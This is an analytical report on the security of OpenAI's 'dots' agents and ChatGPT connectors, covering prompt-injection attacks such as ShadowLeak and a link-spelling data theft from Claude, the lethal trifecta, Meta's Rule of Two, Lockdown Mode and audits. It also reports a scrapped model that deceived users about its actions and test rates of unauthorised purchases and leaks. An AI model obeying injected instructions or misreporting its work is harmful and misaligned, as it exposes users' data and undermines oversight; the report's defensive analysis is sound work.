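### The model and its workspace

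OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) begins with a section on the model titled "A model built to understand what you mean". When a model misunderstands a request in a chat, the user can correct its poor answer, but a dot that misunderstands a goal may spend hours acting on the mistake.

Honesty matters as much as understanding, because the user often relies on the dot's own account of what it has done. On 28 September, the day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other executives made a point of reassuring people that dots would use GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned. OpenAI deserves some credit for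 dropping a model partly over this problem. But users deciding whether to trust a dot's reports would want to know how often GPT-6 Astra makes false ones, not only that it is better than the scrapped model.

GPT-6 Astra's unusual cybersecurity abilities also make it more dangerous if someone hijacks it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for models at this level.

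The next protection in the safety post is a separate workspace for each dot. If a dot opens a malicious file, the file runs on the dot's cloud computer, away from the user's laptop and other people's dots. The workspace gives much less protection to data in connected apps, because the dot can reach the user's mailbox from inside it. PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork also worked in a restricted workspace, by sending files to an address the workspace allowed.

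OpenAI has also described on its developer blog how it protects persistent agents like OpenClaw when it runs them itself. It combines sandboxing and automatic review with monitoring, separate identities for agents, and trusted services that control them from outside. Sandboxing and automatic review resemble the workspace and the separate check in the safety post. When an agent has its own identity, records can distinguish its actions from an employee's. But a dot using a person's connected Gmail account sends email as that person, so the recipient may not know that an agent wrote it.

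### Signing in without seeing the password

OpenAI has explained its sign-in protections in the most detail. Xcelcor, citing OpenAI's help pages, says that when a dot needs to log in to a website, it asks the user, who can choose a login saved in the password manager 1Password, check the site's address and approve the login. The password goes to the browser without reaching the model. Users can also type a password into a form that ChatGPT displays, and OpenAI says it doesn't store that password or show it to the model.

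As with MCP login tokens, this protection does not depend on the model resisting an attack. It fails if the user pastes a password into the chat or leaves one in a document, and OpenAI advises people never to do this.

After the login, though, the dot stays signed in until the session expires, which on some websites takes weeks. One approval therefore lets the dot return many times. An attacker doesn't need the password if a hostile page can get the dot to use the account.

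OpenAI limits what a signed-in dot can do. The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking. Users can also make a dot ask before it opens each new website. These rules cover the most obvious ways to lose money, but they miss many other actions that could cause harm. For example, a dot signed in to an online shop could read past orders or change the delivery address. Neither action moves money, but both would be useful to a thief.

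In a passage that Xcelcor quotes, OpenAI lists its defences against hidden instructions and acknowledges that they "do not eliminate" the risk. It gives no figure in that sentence, so readers cannot tell whether the remaining risk resembles the near-zero failure rates in OpenAI's tests of known connector attacks or the 3.77% that its automated attacker achieved against GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Custom Rules and the separate check

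The safety post also covers Custom Rules, which let users set preferences for what a dot may do. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* (December 2026), Amanda Caswell gives a good example of why people might want them. She is happy for an agent to find a better deal on her internet bill but does not want it to sign her up with a new provider.

Such a rule is harder to write than it looks. "Don't sign me up for anything" would probably stop the dot from switching providers, but it might also stop it from registering for a free webinar the user asked it to attend. If the user narrows the rule to paid contracts, the dot may accept a free trial that turns into a subscription after 30 days. People will find many of these gaps only after the dot has acted.

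How the software applies a rule matters too, as the OpenClaw deletion showed. A rule is much harder to break if a separate program checks each proposed action against it and can block the action.

OpenAI describes "a separate check before dots act", which could be the most important protection because it applies even when the user is asleep. Its value depends on how many harmful actions it catches and on what it reads. If the check reads the same persuasive email as the dot, that email could fool both. If it reads only the user's goal, the rules and the proposed action, an attacker has less influence over it, but it may also miss why an innocent-looking action is harmful.

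Anthropic's auto mode blocks 89% of dangerous commands, which gives a rough idea of what such a check can achieve. If a dot's check performed equally well and an attacker triggered ten independent harmful actions, the chance that at least one got through would be about 69%. Coding commands differ from emails and purchases, so the block rate for dots could be much better or worse, and users would learn more from a measured rate than from any of the descriptions.

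### Memory and long runs

Dots share memories with ChatGPT, although OpenAI had switched memory off in ChatGPT agent as a precaution. Xcelcor reports that, according to OpenAI's help pages, users cannot yet read, change or remove a dot's separate memories. Turning off memory in ChatGPT ends the sharing, but the dot keeps what it has already stored.

Users of ordinary ChatGPT can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but a dot's users have no list of memories to search if they suspect that a web page has planted a false supplier address. They can pause or delete the whole dot, which is drastic if they just want to remove that address.

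Since 2 December, an Activity view has listed what a dot is doing and has done, including each step of a task. This may help a user trace a strange action back to the page that caused it. But the view records actions, so a planted memory might not show up there until it affected one, which could take weeks.

System cards are the natural place to report tests of such risks. OpenAI's recent cards cover models, so results relevant to dots are most likely to appear in the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI reported improved resistance to prompt injection there, which should help dots because they run on the same model. But results for the model don't cover a dot's memory, its saved logins or the separate check, and a user's protection depends on the model and all of these working together.

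To test an always-on agent properly, OpenAI could run several hundred dots for a month in simulated households and offices, send each a few hostile emails and web pages, and compare their behavior on the first and thirtieth days. A dot that has worked for a month has read far more text from strangers than a model reads in one test conversation. The trial would also catch mistakes that build up without an attacker, such as a dot gradually taking on jobs nobody gave it.

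OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before dots launched, proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation. The proposal concerns training, so OpenAI did not break it by launching dots with a blog post. A safety case for dots would have to argue, with evidence, that people can safely leave an agent alone with their mailbox and logins, which is much harder than describing its protections.

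### Finding the safety post

OpenAI published the post on launch day, but some readers would have struggled to find it. The page carries an instruction for search engines not to list it, whereas the launch post can be listed. OpenAI filed the post under both Safety and Security, yet a copy of its *Security* news page from early October shows nothing between items dated 3 and 30 September. The release note for dots directs people to a getting-started guide.

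These may be oversights, and anyone who reached the post from OpenAI's pages would not have noticed them. But they matter to someone who hears about dots from a colleague and searches the web for the risks.

### Texting a dot

On 28 October OpenAI began letting Pro users in the US text their dots through iMessage or RCS, the messaging standard that has replaced SMS on many phones. A dot can also text first when it has relevant news. It uses the same memory and plugins as it does in the app.

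OpenAI explained the limits unusually well for a release note. A dot can exchange texts only with its owner, and the service gives OpenAI no access to the owner's other conversations. Because strangers can't text it, a dot is safer in one respect than the Apple Messages connector, which lets in their texts.

Linq, an outside company, sends and receives the messages for OpenAI. OpenAI reported "extensive penetration testing" of the arrangement, in which its own most advanced models and outside security firms tried to break in. This is an improvement on ChatGPT's release notes, which rarely mention any testing, but OpenAI did not name the firms or report what they found. Penetration testing mainly looks for ways into a system, so it may provide little evidence about whether a dot would follow instructions on a hostile web page.

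Texting could also create a problem outside the system. Once people are used to receiving messages from their dot, a criminal could impersonate it from another number, perhaps asking them to approve a login on a fake page. OpenAI's rule about who can text a dot doesn't prevent this.

### How people reacted

CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, published on launch day, listed OpenAI's intended uses, including scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements, budgeting and writing code, and quoted Altman's description of "an AI helper that always has your back". Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, noted that the event came as OpenAI faced scrutiny over AI safety. Platformer's report linked this concern to dots, warning that giving an agent access to texts, emails and banking information can go badly in many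 ways.

Three weeks later, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but did not trust dots, or Meta's rival agent Muse, with his email, bank details or health records. He worried that someone could take advantage of the agents, or that they might "decide to go beyond the scope of what they are told to do". He believed the companies had rushed them out without enough security.

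Kovetz offered an expert's judgement, which is weaker evidence than a working attack like ShadowLeak. But OpenAI's own statements support both of his worries. The company concedes that hidden instructions may still work, and it had just abandoned a model because the model misled users about its actions. Kovetz advises sharing little with such agents. That would keep people safe, but it would also remove most of the reason to have one. Newton's dot, for example, was useful because it could find the lease.

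### Whether the warnings move responsibility to users

Users who follow all the advice have a lot to do. Xcelcor recommends checking which websites the dot may open, which password manager is connected and whether OpenAI trains on the dot's work, then reading the Activity view once a week. It also suggests starting with a website where a mistake would do little harm. Caswell recommends writing a set of rules first. If something goes wrong, OpenAI can point to the warning it published and the settings it offered.

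People who got dots in September could read on launch day about the model, the workspace, sign-ins and the rules for acting, while people who connected Gmail in June 2025 got a release note that mentioned no risk. More information gives users a better basis for refusing and gives researchers specific promises to test.

A fair test of these views is which protections work for someone who never reads the post. Hiding passwords from the model and requiring the user to take over before a money transfer both work for that person, as does the separate check, if it is effective. OpenAI has kept responsibility for these protections itself. Custom Rules help only people who think of the right rule in advance, and the weekly look at the Activity view helps only those who do it.

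The criticism is strongest on memory. OpenAI warns that hidden instructions can get past its defences, but it has not given users a way to check what the dot has remembered.

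## Trust centers, admin guides and warning labels

OpenAI wrote its safety post on dots for anyone who might create one. The company writes far more for the businesses, universities and hospitals that buy ChatGPT for their staff. These customers receive audit reports, certificates, contracts and manuals. The documents explain how an administrator can stop ChatGPT from emailing outsiders, but not how often a hostile email would manipulate it.

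### What business customers receive

Most of the formal documents are on OpenAI's Trust Portal. The main one is a SOC 2 report, in which independent accountants examine how a company protects its customers' data. The latest report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, and readers need an account to see it. OpenAI also has certificates for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and for related standards on cloud services and personal data.

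OpenAI lists two other credentials on its security page. One is for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and covers both its consumer and business products. The other is an entry in a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. OpenAI writes that the registry evaluated its products, but the badge on the same page reads "Self-Assessment".

OpenAI's *Security measures*, part of its contract terms, commits the company to a penetration test at least once a year. On request, OpenAI tells customers which tests it ran and whether it resolved the problems. Salesforce, a business software company, hosts an older test summary on its compliance site. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* covers a test of OpenAI in December 2023, 18 months before ChatGPT could read Gmail, and leaves out all the findings.

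The audits cover whole products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products, including ChatGPT Business and Codex, and two products for governments. It does not list Plus, Pro, or individual features such as apps or scheduled tasks.

| Document | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An audit of OpenAI's controls over a year | People with a Trust Portal account |
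| ISO 27001 certificate | Confirmation that OpenAI's security management meets the standard | Anyone |
| Penetration-test summary | The tests and whether OpenAI resolved the problems | Customers, on request |
| App security white paper | Risks, controls and a checklist for administrators | Anyone with the link |
| Admin help pages | Current settings and their defaults | Anyone |
| Agent security white paper | Advice on assessing and limiting agents | Anyone who fills in a form |

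### What a SOC 2 audit examines

Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria* lists five categories that a SOC 2 audit can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report includes security, and the company's management chooses from the rest. According to KPMG, the auditors then check the controls the company uses to meet its own commitments to customers. In a Type 2 report like OpenAI's, they also check that the controls worked consistently over time.

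If the auditors looked at how OpenAI handled ShadowLeak, the email attack that Radware reported in June 2025, they might check whether OpenAI recorded the report, judged its severity and fixed the flaw within its own deadline. OpenAI could pass all three checks while the model remained vulnerable to a differently worded email.

The auditors compare OpenAI's controls with what the company promised, and OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* states that the company's safeguards "do not eliminate third-party or prompt-injection risk". An attack that steals an email therefore need not break a commitment, even though it is a failure of confidentiality in the everyday sense.

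OpenAI's report leaves out processing integrity, the category that covers whether a system's processing is accurate and authorised. That category is the closest to the question of whether an assistant acted on a stranger's instructions. Adding it might not answer that question, though. *Can We Truly Audit AI?*, by the audit firm LBMC, argues that auditors can give reasonable assurance about the controls around generative AI but not about its output.

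The audit criteria are also old. As of August 2026, they dated from 2017, with guidance revised in 2022 (Tevora, 2026). KPMG expects the next version to cover AI. Until then, companies can add the 38 controls of ISO 42001 to a SOC 2 report, as the audit firm Schellman suggests. Those controls include assessing the impact of AI systems, which is more relevant to the risks of a feature like memory.

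The audit is still useful to someone connecting a mailbox. OpenAI stores the tokens that give it access to customers' email and files, and a thief who stole them would not need to manipulate a model. Auditors are well suited to checking how a company protects such tokens.

### The app security white paper

OpenAI's white paper on app security is the closest thing the company has to a risk report on connectors. The June 2026 edition is more than 50 pages long and covers several less obvious risks in addition to the warnings about custom MCP servers.

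OpenAI no longer protects data once it is sent to a custom app, even if the customer has arranged for its data to stay in one region. Plugins can include skills with scripts that run on their own, so OpenAI tells organisations to review outside skills before distributing them. An app's on-screen panel can also send the model "whispers", short messages that do not appear in the chat, such as which filter the user has selected. OpenAI treats whispers as untrusted and monitors them, but users have no obvious way to notice a misleading one.

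OpenAI's paper has little on how apps affect each other. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, point out that connected apps share one conversation, so text that one app inserts can stay there over several turns. They call the attack that exploits this "cross-app context poisoning". They counted 888 apps in May 2026, up from 122 in December. OpenAI's paper, published weeks later, advises administrators to review each app's actions separately. Like OpenAI's own plugin reviews, this misses interactions between apps.

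The best control in the paper is the parameter constraint, a rule about what the model may send to a tool. An administrator can limit email recipients to the company's own domain, or let the model search only messages from approved senders. The software enforces the rule regardless of what the model has read. The recipient rule would have stopped the calendar attack of September 2025, but it would not stop a leak through a web address, for which OpenAI relies on other protections.

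Administrators also get logs of the requests sent to each app and what it returned. If a hostile email made ChatGPT search a mailbox for salaries, the search should appear in these logs. OpenAI keeps them for 30 days, so a company that wants them for longer has to download them. If an app turns out to be malicious, OpenAI can disable it immediately and notify affected enterprise administrators.

The paper is inconsistent about confirmations. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT requires the user's approval before any external write action, but two pages later describes settings under which ChatGPT asks only before important actions, or may use apps even more freely. The current admin guide confirms that these looser settings exist, so a security officer who read only the first passage would overestimate the protection. The paper is carelessly edited elsewhere too. A passage on restricting domains cites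 "an internal GTM product knowledge response", apparently a leftover from an internal sales tool.

OpenAI leaves much of the work to administrators. Its checklist includes verifying their domains, trying apps with a small group first, choosing which actions to allow and setting up the logs. It marks parameter constraints as optional. The pilot group is supposed to test whether people see only the files they are entitled to. No step tests what ChatGPT does when the group is sent a hostile email.

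OpenAI gives no test results of its own either. It writes that training has "measurably increased resistance" to prompt injection but omits the measurements and doesn't link to the system cards where it publishes connector scores. It says its monitors and tools can mitigate AgentFlayer, the attack through a poisoned document, but gives no success rate.

OpenAI's companion paper, *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), covers workspace agents, which colleagues can share and run on a schedule or from Slack. It promises the information that security teams need to deploy them "with confidence" and explains roles, logs, approvals and costs, but does not mention prompt injection. It discloses that an agent in Slack generally uses a shared account or its builder's account, because Slack cannot pause to sign in each person. Someone in the channel could therefore benefit from access they lack,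 and a hostile message there could be used to exploit the same access.

### Defaults for large and small customers

According to the admin guide, protection depends on the plan. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, new apps are generally off until an administrator enables them, although new workspaces start with a selection already on. In ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller organisations, apps are on by default, as are the actions that let ChatGPT work with Google Docs, Sheets and Slides.

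OpenAI probably assumes that small firms want the product to work immediately, and many do. But a ten-person accountancy practice has confidential files too, and it is much less likely than a bank to have someone who reads a white paper. It also lacks the role-based controls that would let it try an app with a few people first.

Other vendors leave similar gaps. Microsoft's application card for Copilot has no success rates, and Google published its rates for Gemini in a research paper that few administrators would read. OpenAI's paper also has no success rates but is stronger on controls than either document.

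Vendors are also inconsistent about disclosing attacks. Microsoft issued a public advisory for EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot. But The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid researchers who had hijacked their agents through GitHub Actions, a service for automating software work, but the companies published no advisories. Without an advisory, customers may not know to check their logs for an attack.

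### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is the clearest sign of which features OpenAI considers hard to secure. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers products, and on 4 June began extending it to personal accounts and to Business customers who manage their own subscriptions. Between those dates, personal accounts gained the ability to use Gmail as background for ordinary answers, and Pro users in the US gained the ability to connect their banks.

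OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends Lockdown Mode for a small number of people, such as executives at prominent organisations. The mode blocks routes that a hidden instruction could use to send data out. The table lists the restrictions from OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, alongside how each function could leak data.

| Function | In Lockdown Mode | How it could leak data |
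|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only | A web address can carry private data |
| Images in replies | ChatGPT may not show them | Loading an image sends its address to a server |
| Deep research | Off | It opens many pages without the user |
| Agent mode | Off | It can fill in forms on websites |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No access to the network | A program can send data to any site it can reach |
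| File downloads for analysis | Off | The request goes to an outside server |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the mode's protections | An email or shared file can carry data |

The restriction on images targets the route used by AgentFlayer and by SpAIware, which leaked conversations through ChatGPT's Mac app. Turning off deep research removes the route ShadowLeak used. Saved pages help because loading them sends no request outside OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server never receives the web address containing the data.

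OpenAI wrote that it entirely disables some features, including deep research, when it cannot provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety", meaning protection that works regardless of what the model does. A year after the deep research system card relied on a ban on arbitrary web addresses, OpenAI was evidently unwilling to guarantee that such protections would work.

Willison approves of the design. In *OpenAI Help* (Willison, 2026), he argues that the easiest part of his lethal trifecta to remove is a way to send data out, and that the new setting removes it without relying on another AI system to judge what is safe. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

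That inference is fair, but the default does include some protection. OpenAI describes a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from a conversation that is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it would send and asks for approval, or blocks the request. Safe Url has to recognise the data to protect it, whereas Lockdown Mode cuts the connection. Most people would find Lockdown Mode too restrictive for everyday use, since it removes much of what the agent and research features are for, and Finances does not work in it at all.

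The mode does not stop hidden instructions from reaching the model, and it leaves memory, file uploads and Codex's network access unchanged. In principle, a hostile file could plant a false memory while the mode was on. If the user then turned the mode off for one chat, which takes two clicks, that memory could influence a conversation with live web access. OpenAI warns that "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" may still leak data.

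Employees in Lockdown Mode may also have more apps available than people at home, because administrators choose which apps remain. To help administrators choose, OpenAI rates app actions as high or medium risk, with no low-risk category. Any action by an untrusted app is high risk, and so is writing to a place that outsiders might see, even through a trusted app. Reading from a trusted app, such as a company mailbox, is medium risk. OpenAI wrote these ratings for people who face unusual threats, but they are more informative than the default for everyone else, which lets ChatGPT read a connected mailbox without asking.

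### "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI introduced its "Elevated Risk" labels on the same day as Lockdown Mode. They are easier for ordinary users to find because they appear in the product itself, beside certain features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser. OpenAI's example is the Codex setting that gives the coding agent internet access, where developers see the label with an explanation of what the setting changes, what could go wrong and when it is appropriate.

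OpenAI's stated reason is that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address some risks of features that use the network, and that users should be able to decide for themselves. Someone about to switch on a setting is more likely to read three sentences beside it than a system card.

A label is either present or absent, so a user cannot tell from it whether a feature fails once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. The announcement refers to "a short list" of features without giving the list. OpenAI says it will remove a label once security advances have sufficiently reduced the risk for general use, but it does not define "sufficiently", so if a label disappeared, a user would have to trust that the risk had fallen.

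### Carnegie Mellon's checklist

Some customers write the guidance their users need. Carnegie Mellon University's *Use ChatGPT Edu Connectors* has a plain-language safety checklist for students and staff. It advises people to turn on a connector only when a task requires it, name the source and the action in the prompt, revoke access after sensitive work, and stop the chat if ChatGPT behaves strangely.

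The university's most valuable advice is to turn off the automatic use of Gmail, Calendar and Contacts in chat, which restores the step OpenAI removed in August 2025. A student who does this can still use ChatGPT to search a mailbox, but it should no longer open the mailbox during unrelated conversations.

Other items help less. Reviewing an unknown document before asking for a summary might have exposed AgentFlayer, though its text was tiny and white. Clearing the browser's history does nothing about data that has left through OpenAI's servers. Stopping when something looks odd only works if the attack is visible, and ShadowLeak was invisible.

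The page also shows how quickly such guidance ages. It states that connectors cannot compose an email in Gmail, which stopped being true for paid plans in June 2026. A reader who relied on this statement would underestimate what a hidden instruction could attempt. Carnegie Mellon did not date the page, so readers cannot easily tell that it is outdated.

### Who can use these documents

This material is often more useful to an administrator than a system card, because it describes controls they can act on, such as a rule that blocks email to outsiders as soon as it is set, rather than failure rates. OpenAI also revises the white paper and lists the changes at the back, with entries for November 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. In one entry, it discloses something few vendors volunteer, that a control on company accounts had not worked for GitHub when the paper first came out.

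The help pages have no such record and show only how recently OpenAI updated them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reported in June 2026 that personal accounts in Lockdown Mode could still use connectors that read already synced data. The current page no longer includes that exception, and a reader who had relied on it would not learn when OpenAI removed it. The white paper also goes out of date. It has pages of detail on how OpenAI protects data synced through administrator-managed sync, which the company retired on 16 October 2026, four months after publishing them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

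Individual subscribers gain little from most of these documents. They can read the white paper, but they cannot set parameter constraints, export app logs or ask for a penetration-test summary. For protection, they have Lockdown Mode, the labels and the permission settings.

Researchers must also accept confidentiality terms on behalf of their employer before reading the copy of OpenAI's audit in Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report*. Such terms are normal because these reports can contain details useful to attackers. However, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) on its public website. That report covers only the design of one platform's controls on a single day, so publishing it revealed much less than publishing a year-long audit of ChatGPT would.

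Regulators may be able to demand the confidential documents, but an audit of controls would not give them a failure rate for a particular feature. Customers would struggle to measure one themselves. VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay* notes that OpenAI's automated attacker can see the reasoning of the model it attacks, whereas most companies see only the model's answers and lack the means to run such tests. OpenAI has the tools to test a mailbox with the recipient rule on and off, and the two failure rates would help an administrator decide whether to apply the "optional" constraint.

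## Which features changed the risk

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI announced five updates to ChatGPT and Codex in one list. One let ChatGPT read a Mac user's text messages and send new ones. Another kept pinned chats in sync between the desktop app and the iPhone. OpenAI described each of them in two sentences and a link. The messages connector lets anyone with the user's phone number send text that the model can read, while syncing pinned chats only changes where a list appears. To judge which releases change the risk, readers need criteria that don't depend on how much a company writes about them.

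### The lethal trifecta

Willison set out the best-known criteria in June 2025, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He argued that an assistant is exposed to data theft when it can read private data, receive text that an attacker controls, and send data out. One successful prompt injection can then be enough to steal the data.

An outsider can steal a user's data through an assistant only if the assistant can access private data, reads content the outsider controls, and can send information out. An assistant that reads only its user's own notes may email the wrong person, but no outsider can instruct it to. An assistant that browses the web without any information about its user may follow a hostile page's instructions, but it has no private data to leak. If an assistant can read a mailbox but cannot contact anything outside, a hostile email might make it give the user a false phone number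 for the bank, but the attacker won't receive the user's bank statements.

Willison listed 17 products and features that had been hit by this kind of attack since April 2023, and wrote that vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. People who combine tools from different companies cannot rely on such a fix, because no vendor is responsible for the combination.

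Deep research could already browse the web, which exposed it to text from strangers and gave it a way to send data out. The Gmail connector of June 2025 added access to private email, so a single release was enough to combine all three risks.

| Deep research | Private data | Text from strangers | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the connector | What the user typed or uploaded | Web pages | Web requests |
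| With Gmail connected | Years of email | Web pages, and any email a stranger sends | Web requests |

OpenAI gives a similar example in its explanation of prompt injection, in which a misleading email gets the model to look for bank statements in the mailbox and share them with the attacker. The same connector would be much safer in an assistant that couldn't access the web or send anything.

The set can also be complete without a connector. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude, which had memories of its user and a tool for opening web pages. Anthropic did not let the tool open addresses that Claude had made up, so Claude could not add private data to an address. But the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to find its user's profile by following links, one for each letter of the alphabet. Claude's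 choice of links spelled out the answer, and the site's server could record it. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

The risk depends on how much private data an assistant can reach, as well as whether it can reach any. ChatGPT users who had memory and web access already had a small version of the trifecta before they connected Gmail. The connector raised what they could lose from a few facts to their correspondence.

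### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers attacks that change something. Its name comes from a Chromium browser rule under which programmers should combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta's version lists three properties of an agent:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
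- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these in a session until research produces a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

"Change state" means altering something such as a file, a booking or a message's status. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions for the model to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The trifecta does not apply because no data leaves the mailbox, but the user may miss the deadline and lose money, and Meta's rule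 would flag this assistant.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The developer could remove A by letting the bot read email only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. To limit C, the developer could let the bot send email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

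ChatGPT's default is closest to the last design, because it normally asks before sending email. But opening a web address also counts as communicating externally. Meta's imaginary travel assistant may open only addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it builds itself. That restriction would have stopped ShadowLeak, which stole data from deep research through a web address.

An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose its outside connection before opening internal files, with no way to switch back. ChatGPT could similarly allow live web pages in a chat only until the model first opens the mailbox. That would be less restrictive than Lockdown Mode, which limits the web in every chat.

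*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) praised Meta's rule for covering harms that Willison's own trifecta leaves out. In a Hacker News thread on the article, he then criticized the rule because untrustworthy input and the ability to change things can cause harm even without private data (simonw, 2025). For example, the attack that opened the windows in a Gemini user's home needed only a calendar invitation and a tool connected to the house. Meta's rule is therefore better for spotting dangerous combinations than for declaring a pair safe.

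### What the rules leave out

Persistence needs its own criterion because both rules cover what an assistant can do at one time, while a planted memory can carry an attack from one chat to another. Someone checking each chat separately could approve both the chat where a hostile file planted the memory and the later chat where the model acted on it.

Scheduled tasks also change the risk because they can run while the user is absent. Meta acknowledges that its rule fits background processes poorly, since asking a person for approval may be disruptive or ineffective.

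Turning a feature on by default increases the number of users, and so the number of people a weakness can affect. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly the number of users multiplied by the attacks each receives and the chance that an attack works. As an illustration, if 10 million people each received one attack a year and 0.1% of attacks worked, there would be 10,000 victims a year. A developer tool with 50,000 users, the same number of attacks per person and a 5% success rate would have 2,500, although each user's risk would be 50 times higher.

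Write actions add risk even without an attacker, because the assistant can make harmful mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution, yet GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak, in 18.8% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model that powers dots, did so in 3.4%. Instructions about when to ask the user cut Sol's rate to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. OpenAI designed these cases to be difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary tasks go wrong.

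Those instructions did not reduce Astra's rate of leaks in particular, which was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them. A model can ask for approval only if it recognises that an action is risky, and it may not notice that a document it is about to share contains private information.

### The features compared

The table applies the criteria to seven ChatGPT features and two controls, which are updates that should rate low if the criteria work. One control is the syncing of pinned chats. The other is Healthcare Public Data, a plugin for US clinicians that OpenAI introduced on 1 September 2026. Its nine read-only apps search public sources, such as clinical trials, medication information and Medicare data, and have no access to patients' charts.

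The verdicts describe how much each feature changed the risk when it arrived, given what ChatGPT could already do. They are judgements because nobody has measured all the features in the same way.

| Feature | What it added | Lasts beyond one chat | Runs without the user | Default and reach | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins, 2023 | Any of the three parts, depending on the plugin | No | No | Users chose plugins; a waitlist, then a beta | Large for a small group |
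| Memory, from 2024 | Private data in ordinary chats | Yes | Partly, through background summaries | On by default for many people | Large, mainly by prolonging other attacks |
| Mailbox connectors, from 2025 | Private data and strangers' text; later, sending | No, unless memory stores the contents | No | Users connect an account; ChatGPT then searches it automatically in ordinary chat | Very large |
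| Developer mode, 2025 | Any tool, including write actions | Tools stay connected | No | Users switch it on; for developers | Large for each user, but few users |
| Scheduled tasks, 2025 | None of the three parts | Yes | Yes | Users create each task | Small for reminders, moderate for tasks that read email |
| Event-triggered tasks, 2026 | None of the three parts | Yes | Yes, and an outsider can start a run | Plus and Pro users create each task | Large |
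| Dots, 2026 | All three parts in one agent | Yes | Yes | Users create a dot; Pro and Business Premium at first | Very large for each user |
| Pinned-chat sync, 2026 | Nothing | No change | No | People using the same Codex account on two devices | None |
| Healthcare Public Data, 2026 | Public text, and search terms that go to outside sources | No | No | Eligible US clinicians install it | Very small |

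Plugins get a high rating because they were the first feature to connect ChatGPT to outside companies' services, and an attacker could steal an email using two ordinary plugins. The damage was limited because users had to join a beta and pick their own plugins, and a hostile page could affect only people who had a dangerous pair switched on.

Memory did much less harm on its own. Saved details such as a toddler's love of jellyfish are of little use to an attacker, who still needs some way to reach them. The feature gets a high rating because it was on by default for many people and could make a single successful attack last for months. It also added a little private data to chats that already had web access, which is the situation Paul exploited in Claude.

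Mailbox connectors changed the risk for more people than any other feature in the table except memory, and supplied far more private data. The most important date may be 12 August 2025, when ChatGPT began to use connected Gmail accounts automatically in ordinary chat. This added no new service, so a count of new capabilities would miss it, but it meets the criteria because it changed the default.

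For the person using it, developer mode is more dangerous than a standard connector, because a malicious server can both supply the hostile text and receive the stolen data. The risk to the public as a whole is lower because only people who switched the mode on were exposed.

Scheduled and event-triggered tasks show most clearly why a risk check should look beyond the trifecta. Both use data and tools that ChatGPT already had, so checking for the trifecta's three parts would find no change. That result is right for a passport reminder, but a daily inbox summary adds risk because it reads strangers' text unattended. Event-triggered tasks are riskier still because the sender decides when they run.

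A dot scores high on every criterion except reach. It also has by far the best test results of any feature in the table, which are relevant to whether these verdicts still hold.

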